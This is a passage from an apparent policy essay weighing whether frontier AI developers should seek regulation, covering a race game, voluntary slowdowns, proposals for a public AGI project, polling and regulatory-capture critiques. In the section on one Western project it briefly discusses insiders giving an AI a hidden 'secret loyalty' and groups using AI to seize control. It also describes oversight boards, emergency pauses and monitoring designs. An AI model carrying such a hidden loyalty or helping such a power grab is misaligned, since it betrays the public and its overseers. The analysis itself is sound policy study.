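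Hayek's point therefore counts against giving an agency broad powers before it has the expertise to use them, and OpenAI's plan to build up CAISI first addresses this concern. But the plan is risky if METR is right about the speed. An agency that spends two years hiring may get its authority after the decisions it was supposed to supervise have been made. Licensed private testers would partly solve this problem, because they could start work while the government was still recruiting, and officials could act on their findings. The main risk would then be that the testers do poor work.

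### The race as a two-developer game

The third reason is competition. A simple game shows why a developer might sincerely want a law that would punish it for what it is doing now. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risk and neither gains on the other. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

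| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing gets A 1 more whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

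If a law imposes an expected penalty *p* on any developer that races, racing yields 4 − *p* against a developer that paces and 2 − *p* against one that races. Pacing yields 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is dominant when *p* > 1. Both developers then pace and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. If *p* is below 1, both still race and are worse off than without the law, because they also incur the penalty.

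The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A fine worth 4 with a one-in-five chance of detection comes to 0.8, which is too little to deter. With a one-in-three chance it comes to about 1.3, which is enough. Audits and embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection, so they matter as much as the fines. The size of the fine matters too, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A power to block training or release avoids the problem of setting a large enough fine, because it removes the gain from racing alone.

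The penalty must also apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A paces and B races, and A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had with no law. A developer is in this position if it binds itself by a promise, or if its government regulates it while leaving foreign competitors, such as those in China, free to race.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which gives voluntary agreements a better chance than the single game suggests. Suppose each paces until the other breaks the agreement and then races forever, and each values the next round's payoff at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is worth at least as much as breaking it if *d* is at least 0.5. If the breach stays secret for one extra round, the developer that broke the agreement gets 4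 twice, which raises the minimum *d* to about 0.71. Patient developers that can see inside each other's laboratories might therefore manage without a law. But the agreement breaks down if one round could settle the race permanently. Recursive self-improvement might do that by giving the winner a lead that nobody could close, so that no later punishment would matter.

The payoffs are illustrative, and the case for a penalty depends on their order. A developer that took its own warnings seriously might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, because it would also suffer in any disaster. It would then do best to pace if the other developer paced, but still to race if the other raced. Two such developers would each mainly need proof that the other was pacing, so inspection might be enough and heavy fines would add little.

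### From "not us alone" to "this government"

The reasons so far support the claim that a developer should not decide alone, but they do not yet show that the US government of 2026 should decide instead. Congress, federal agencies, the states, the courts, an international body or independent organisations could each make some of the decisions. OpenAI moves quickly from the strengths of democracies in general to the claim that the United States is particularly well placed. But people in other countries also bear the risks of American models, and they have no vote in American elections.

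A developer that asks for a law now also cannot know who will write it or who will apply it in five years. The administration called pacing a hoax in September, then signed a voluntary accord with the companies that same month. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature. This uncertainty is a reason to ask for a statute with fixed criteria and a procedure that courts can review, which would constrain officials as well as companies.

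Amodei has his own reasons to want such constraints. In June, he warned that a government could use fully automated drones to carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, or use AI to infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Someone with those fears should hesitate to give that government unlimited authority over the companies that build AI. His proposals confine the authority to listed risks and require a defined process for using it.

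OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether states should keep a role. OpenAI wanted a strong federal framework to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, so that developers would face one set of rules. Under its June framework, Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. By November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A floor would give developers somewhat less certainty. But California could still act if federal regulation proved weak, so the case for law would depend less on trusting one government.

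Courts would provide another check. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about the states and liability, but doubts that liability could be enough on its own. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce its existing rules much more aggressively. That would not require a request from developers, so they would have no chance to shape one.

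A flawed regulator might still be better than the present arrangement, in which the developer decides. Much depends on the regulator's powers. An agency that can only block what developers do will sometimes delay a useful model for no good reason, but society can usually recover from that. An agency that can also order a developer to build something or remove a safeguard can do far more damage. Officials who can only block a model could still threaten to do so to extract other concessions. Even so, if developers should not decide alone, it is much easier to defend giving a particular government a narrow power to block than giving it general control.

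### Whether developers should restrain themselves first

Critics also question the developers' sincerity, because a company that believes its work could cause a catastrophe can stop without waiting for Congress. If it carries on while calling for a law, perhaps it does not believe its own warnings, or it cares more about something else. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead on November 19, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

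Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported that month. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had already addressed the argument to individual employees, who can leave without persuading a board.

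Some of this criticism concerns Amodei's character, which has little bearing on whether a rule requiring tests before release is a good one. But his motives do affect how closely legislators should read a draft written by Anthropic, since its details may favour the company. Karpf's criticism of voluntary monitoring strengthens the case for legislation. He points out that bank supervisors work among a bank's employees only because the government requires it, and he doubts that such monitoring works without the threat of heavy fines.

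The developers' main reply is that if one of them holds back alone, less careful developers will take the lead. In the game, a developer that paces alone gets a payoff of 1 while the others keep racing. Amodei adds that stopping AI development is infeasible. He also thinks it would be undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

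Amodei also thinks that a careful company at the front can get the others to improve their practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Leaving the frontier would weaken this influence, but Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead still has some of it. Mowshowitz builds on this concession. He argues that by leading, Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, this does more harm than good, and a company could promote good practices from second place.

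The reply also depends on how bad the developer thinks racing is. Someone who expects a race between two developers to end in disaster should value it at less than 2. If it is worth less than the 1 that comes from being left behind, pacing is the better choice even when the other developer races. Critics who want Anthropic to stop, or its staff to leave, may think a race is that dangerous. Amodei evidently doesn't, since he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Much of the dispute about hypocrisy is about the size of the risk and how far one company's withdrawal would reduce it.

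A developer can slow down somewhat without stopping, and Anthropic reports having done so. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. The company also limited internal use of another frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it held back general releases until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, had improved. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders of capability research.

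To limit self-improvement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it at once. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For now it is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI has also slowed down. It disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

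Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. It looks smaller beside METR's estimate, because a company that improves its models at twice last year's rate would still make nearly 1.8 times last year's progress after losing six weeks.

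Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can restrain itself a little and stay competitive, so competition is no excuse for doing nothing until a law passes. But it has not shown that a developer could wait 90 days after every major model while its competitors did not. The record so far fits both the defenders' view that a company will slow down as far as its lead allows and the critics' view that it will slow down only as far as it can without much sacrifice. A bill containing the full waiting period would be a better test, because Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals once they hinder the company. Earlier evidence will come in January, when Amodei will decide whether to extend the training delay, as he has said he will if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

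## The case for handing frontier work to a public project

Under even the strictest law Amodei has proposed, private companies would still hold the weights of frontier models, compete for customers and keep the profits, while officials checked their work and sometimes stopped it. Advocates of a public project think such a law would leave the main problems unsolved. They want governments to develop frontier AI themselves or direct the companies that do.

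In a question-and-answer session on X in early 2026, around the time of the Department of War's threat against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of cognitive work. Altman was speculating, and OpenAI was not offering to hand over its work. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he did not think nationalisation very likely on the current trajectory, and he stressed close partnership between governments and developers. Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said in the same session that the company's contracts would not compel it to give the military access to an AGI.

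### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that AI systems would then speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies or manage its dangers. He predicted that the US government would be debating a government-led AGI programme by 2026 or 2027 and would have one by 2027 or 2028. He thought developers might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the state and the cloud providers, without the government needing to seize anything, and work for the military much as Lockheed Martin does.

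The debate is timely. A congressional advisory commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and by June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn had drafted a bill that mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, as The Cairo Review noted. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. But no government project exists as of the end of 2026. The June executive order rejected even a licensing scheme, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

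Aschenbrenner expected danger to push the government towards a project, and there is still a year or two left for his forecast to come true. The Cairo Review lists four developments that would make a takeover more likely: a model crossing a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learning of a major training run too late, the military coming to depend on frontier models, or a breakthrough by China. It describes Mythos as an early case of the first. When Mythos and Fable 5 alarmed the government, however, it restricted access to them, and it has not so far taken over the company.

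### Security, racing and consent

A state's clearest advantage over a company is security. Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of protection for model weights, and only the top two should stop a determined state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had yet reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the higher levels, a frontier developer's staff might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, tell investigators about their finances, drug use and sex lives, and need permission to attend a conference abroad. A company that imposed all this alone would probably lose recruits to its competitors. Parts of it might also be illegal, because a US employer cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to.

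Developers need the government's help to keep out foreign spies. But the government could provide that help, or require the same protection everywhere, without owning any laboratories. Better security also matters less if Chinese developers keep releasing the weights of models close to the frontier, as they did with Kimi K3, because guarding American weights would then protect a lead of only some months.

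A public project could do more than a law to prevent racing. In the two-developer game described earlier, a law has to detect and punish the developer that races. If one body ran both laboratories, it would care about their combined payoff, which is 6 if both pace, 5 if one races and 4 if both race. With no rival to overtake, it would have both laboratories pace even if there were no penalty for racing.

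Handing frontier development to a public project works only if the project absorbs every serious competitor. If Anthropic alone handed over its laboratory, the United States would still have five competing frontier developers, one of them public. A developer that favours a public project therefore has good reason to make its offer conditional on the others joining.

The argument from consent is that AI may change society so much that no private owner should decide how it happens. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes this case from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to cause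 any smaller harm. That is unfair, because the threshold limits only one power of one regulator, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to remain liable for carelessness. But the bill does illustrate his wider complaint, because a company that creates the risk is helping to decide how much of it the public must accept.

Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, and one told him how much France had paid for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and sees the Defense Production Act as the way to gain that control.

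The law makes it very difficult for the government to expropriate AI companies. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its own orders first, and Belfield expects expropriation to meet strong legal and political opposition. Buying the companies would avoid that problem, but Senator Sanders's office values half the stock of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, so all of it would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

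A nationalised laboratory would also answer to the voters of only one country. Belfield therefore prefers a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks an allied project of this kind against a purely national one and against private companies on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
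| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps are. But they count against a purely American project, because private companies rank above it on four of the seven properties. The allied project ranks first on five properties but last on feasibility.

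### How a centralised project would work

Belfield's project would begin as a pilot. The participating governments would agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. A lead contractor and several subcontractors would then build a computing cluster, probably in the United States. He models this on the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and cost overruns. If the pilot produced a good frontier model, the partners would build a larger cluster for the next generation and decide every year or two whether to continue.

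Pooling computing power matters because frontier training is expensive. Extrapolating from 2024 trends, Belfield calculated that a single frontier training run could cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. The cluster needed to run it would typically cost about ten times as much.

Once the project was going well, it would absorb its competitors by controlling the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else for a set period. Other companies could buy them after the project had moved on to the next generation. No law would forbid a private frontier training run, but a company outside the project would lack the hardware for one. It could still train smaller models or build products on the project's models.

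*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might get the same result alone. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. By monopolising computing power, the government could in effect ban rival training runs without nationalising any company. It is uncertain whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

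Researchers would join the project directly or work for its contractors. Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred of them moving to a secure site. Many secure government facilities admit only citizens, and some exclude people with close relatives in hostile countries, so the project would lose some of the people who build frontier models now. Belfield expects the security rules to harm recruitment and slow research. This would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to win a race, but it might not bother people who mainly want to control the pace of development.

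American security agencies would guard the weights. People in the participating countries could use the model online, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that no licensee copied the model or trained dangerous abilities into it.

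The US government would make the final decisions. Belfield considered voting arrangements like those of international bodies, but he thinks Washington would fear gridlock or being outvoted. Allies and companies would have a right to be informed and consulted, and they could withdraw. Threatening to withdraw would give allies some leverage, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. The allied project's high score for legitimacy therefore depends on partners being able to object or leave, since they would have no vote.

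Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a government project safer if one exists, without taking a position on whether to centralise. In this design, Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Technical teams would send reports to the board, designated officials in the executive branch, internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.

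These reports would be due at regular intervals (for instance, every quarter), whenever the project increased its effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

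Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Work would also stop at set checkpoints until the project had made an affirmative case that continuing was safe. Employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and whoever received a concern would have to record and resolve it. One unit would prepare for foreign threats, stolen weights and attempted power grabs, and another would develop ways to verify international agreements. The project would also limit research done by AI. Above all, its leaders should stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely.

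Most of this would suit a private developer too. The main addition is a board with the legal power to overrule the developer. But the board would be part of the same government that paid for the model and wanted to use it, so its independence would depend on how far the executive branch respected its refusals.

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared a single project with several competing ones. Their best guess was that centralising would probably be bad on balance, but they were very unsure, and thought that nobody should be confident of the opposite either.

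The clearest benefit of a single project would be less racing between Western developers. Even this gain would probably be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, which gives companies an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look responsible.

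Centralising could make theft more or less likely. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Davidson and Hadshar think centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly skilled and would have the strongest motive. They are also unsure whether it would speed up or slow down the race with China.

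A public project would increase the danger of concentrated power. With no Western competitor, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems widely, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Someone inside could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, because fewer outside experts could expose it. In the worst case, a small group could use the system to take permanent control of the country.

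The founders of a project could build in checks and balances and require it to sell access. But its leaders could later reverse those policies, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its competitors. Forethought had seen no plan that looked anywhere near strong enough to restrain a project once it became very powerful. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the following year would help, but it could also fail to restrain the project if the president ignored it.

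Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that the government can secure several companies well enough and that it can regulate the worst of the race between them. Events in 2026 only weakly support the second assumption, since developers voluntarily delayed some models but Congress set no binding limits on their pace. The conclusion would also change if China did not speed up in response to centralisation, or if somebody designed a project that could reliably share access and prevent a coup.

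It also depends on the size of the other dangers. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many estimates. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, whom Ackerman cites, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone who agrees with Hubinger might accept much more concentrated power to reduce that risk, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a single project would reduce it by much.

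Aschenbrenner's supporters might reply that a single project is coming anyway, so developers should help to design a good one. Davidson and Hadshar accept that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but they see no proof that it is. Rising costs point towards fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. For instance, if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

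They care more about how well a government designs the arrangement than about the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its own. Or the companies could carry on separately but need a central body's approval for any training run for a significantly more capable model. This second design is close to the law Amodei asked for in November, so a developer that wants the benefits of central control could support that law without giving up its laboratory.

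Another possible answer to concentrated power is to spread control among governments. The philosopher William MacAskill, who commented on drafts of their analysis, tentatively concluded in a January 2026 note for Forethought that an international AGI project is feasible and desirable. He included a draft treaty but warned that its details were almost certainly wrong. Hadshar has discussed a design modelled on Intelsat, which began as an international consortium for communications satellites. On a Forethought podcast, she said the design would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

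### Shares and contracts

Partial public ownership would keep several companies in business and give the public some of the gains. Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*) reported in July that the shares under OpenAI's 5% proposal would go to US sovereign funds. President Trump had already spoken favorably of public stakes in June. Lichtenberg (2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*) quotes him calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution".

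With 5% of the votes, the government could not choose the board, and it would have no special right to learn about a model the company had not yet released.

Senator Sanders's bill would go much further. An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). With half the votes, the commission could defeat most shareholder proposals, and with some support from other investors it could replace directors. But it would still have to act through a board, and directors depend on executives for much of what they know. To stop a dangerous training run, the commission would first need directors who understood the danger and were willing to give up income.

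Paying about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year, as Sanders's office suggests, would cost $340 billion a year, which is a return of nearly 5% on a $7 trillion fund. If the same companies gave up 5% of their stock instead of half, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and the same rate of return would pay each person about $100 a year.

A government can also share the gains without owning shares, for example by taxing profits. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) did not oppose government shareholdings but thought there were better ways to reach the senator's goals. AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that Altman suggested in November 2025 that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the returns. A government that owned the data centres could decide who used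 them, which might give it more control over training than a small shareholding would.

Soft nationalisation by contract works by making developers depend on the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Each contract's maximum value is about a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so a developer could afford to lose the money. The government would gain more influence if developers came to rely on it for chips, electricity, security clearances and secure facilities. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will end up much like defence contractors, privately owned but obliged to put the government first in a crisis.

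A contract mostly gives the government a say over its own use of a model. The military could get the system it wants while the developer trains the next one as fast as before. The government can extend its influence with threats, and Fortune, as quoted by Slashdot, described the Department of War's threat against Anthropic as "a sort of soft nationalization". But that threat was meant to loosen safeguards, so contracts may not produce the greater caution that some advocates of a public project want.

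### Public opinion

In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 81% among people aged 18 to 29. Gizmodo reported that support fell to 64% when the question named Senator Sanders, though 48% of Republicans still agreed.

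Polls find much less support for government ownership of companies. In July 2026, Opinion Today (2026) highlighted a CNBC poll that found voters wary of it. A year earlier, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 56% of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a significant stake in a private company. People may be more willing to tax a rich industry for a fund that belongs to them than to let the government buy into business generally. Question wording probably also explains part of the gap.

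People seem more interested in getting money from AI than in controlling it. Of the seven policy ideas in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular, at 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. None of these questions covered whether a government should run the laboratories.

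Americans have become more suspicious of technology companies. In 2019, 58% of voters saw big government as the greater threat to the country's future, and 35% chose technology companies. By 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. But CBS News found that most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately.

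## The case against asking: capture, competition and limited government

Some people who distrust government AI policy conclude that developers should not invite more of it. Libertarians fear state control over an information technology, and some investors fear rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Some progressives want strict rules but don't want AI companies to shape them.

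### State control of information technology

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the libertarian case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He observes that people have called for central control of every major communications technology, usually in the name of safety, security or jobs. He thinks such control slows progress because nobody knows in advance which designs will succeed. Competing companies find out by trying, and some of today's leading AI developers were unknown a few years ago. If officials choose which companies and designs to support, he expects companies to concentrate on pleasing officials.

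One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with that of the companies it already relies on. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board. Kahn decided that only abolishing it would help passengers, and Congress abolished it.

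But Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, the safety agency Amodei modelled his June proposal on. The history of the airlines is therefore strong evidence against an agency that limits the number of AI companies or controls their prices, but much weaker evidence against one that tests models for dangerous abilities. Safety agencies can instead fail by being too lenient. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

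Thierer's other main concern is speech. People increasingly get information from AI models, so officials with power over developers could influence what the public reads. He points out that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that a government shareholder might gain access to the questions people ask chatbots. Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that officials can predict which companies will succeed. In 1998, a Fortune headline declared that Yahoo had won the search wars, and a government that had then invested in Yahoo would have backed the wrong company.

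Huddleston and DeHaven would rather enforce existing law against specific harms, such as fraud and civil rights abuses, and restrict the government's own use of AI. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on the uses of AI can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, because they raise costs for every business that adopts the technology.

Both essays mainly oppose government ownership, and Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative to it. Applying their arguments to a developer that asks only for safety tests requires believing that the tests will lead to greater government control. Sacks does argue that alarming talk from developers invites nationalisation, and Thierer notes that proposals for it revived after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. This is a real risk for the company, but if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic believed, keeping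 quiet would have protected the company by leaving the public uninformed.

### Sacks's objections

Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He has since made three objections that are more specific.

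Sacks's most recent objection is cost. After Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Sacks wrote that the proposed rules were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

Sacks also expects an AI agency to cause delay. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that he compared such an agency to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In his view, models would wait for approval while China imposed no such constraint. He also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

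Finally, he suspects a cartel. When developers backed pacing in September, he told them to go ahead without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that these companies are the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to pursue it. He objected to suspending antitrust law for them and to an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

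Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. A developer that follows Sacks's advice therefore has to slow down alone or risk a lawsuit. Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Amodei wants developers to stay liable under his proposed law, so approval would not replace liability.

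### Why an industry might want regulation

Sacks's charge of capture draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. People have associated the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler ever since, though he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

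Stigler's theory starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its product (as butter producers wanted to do to margarine), or enforce its prices. He thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Subsidies are less attractive because they draw newcomers who take a share. He used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy, although the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year and a subsidy worth as much to the industry would have cost half that.

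He gave two examples of closed industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried grew greatly and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived every year.

Voters put up with regulatory capture because each of them loses too little to organise against it. ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake find it easier to organise. Frontier developers are such a group. Their future competitors are even less able to organise than voters, because companies that don't exist yet cannot lobby.

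Frontier models lose their value quickly, so a shared slowdown could also raise developers' profits, even if everyone who proposed it was thinking only of safety. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and then earns $200 million a month. It makes a profit of $200 million if a better model displaces it after six months, and $800 million if that takes nine months. Developers might therefore welcome a slower schedule for purely commercial reasons.

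The progressive commentator Egberto Willies makes a similar argument in *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model—Not Humanity* (2026). He suspects that developers want government help because they are spending enormous sums and face growing competition. He still wants a law, but a different one, with independent testing, mandatory incident reports and legal liability.

Under Stigler's theory, regulation can favour small companies over large ones. He noted that small firms gain influence when decisions become political, and that the oil import quotas gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. Anyone who argues that an AI law would be captured by the largest companies therefore has to explain why, when Congress might instead protect start-ups in its members' districts.

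### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Sacks points to compliance costs. If a law cost every AI developer $20 million a year for audits, documentation and security, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

If both companies would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the large one's profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.98 billion, while the small one's $10 million profit would become a $10 million loss. At that margin, a developer would need $100 million in revenue to break even, so smaller ones would have to find investors willing to wait for a profit, sell the company or close.

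The result changes if a rule applies only to developers above a threshold. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table applies a revenue threshold and a computing threshold separately to the $20 million bill.

| Developer | No threshold | Revenue above $500 million | Frontier-scale training only |
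|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in revenue, trains frontier models | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 million in revenue, adapts existing models | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| $50 million in revenue, trains a frontier model | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The last figure is less of a burden than it looks, because a start-up that can train a frontier model has large investors behind it. If training costs $1 billion, a $20 million bill adds only 2%. A revenue threshold would exempt this start-up, even though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's. A computing threshold would cover it while exempting a business that customises somebody else's model.

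A revenue threshold also penalises companies that grow just past it. At a 20% profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue makes $99.8 million. Once it passes $500 million and has to pay $20 million in compliance costs, it needs $599 million in revenue to make the same profit. Some companies might stay small or sell themselves to a larger competitor. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing the duties in.

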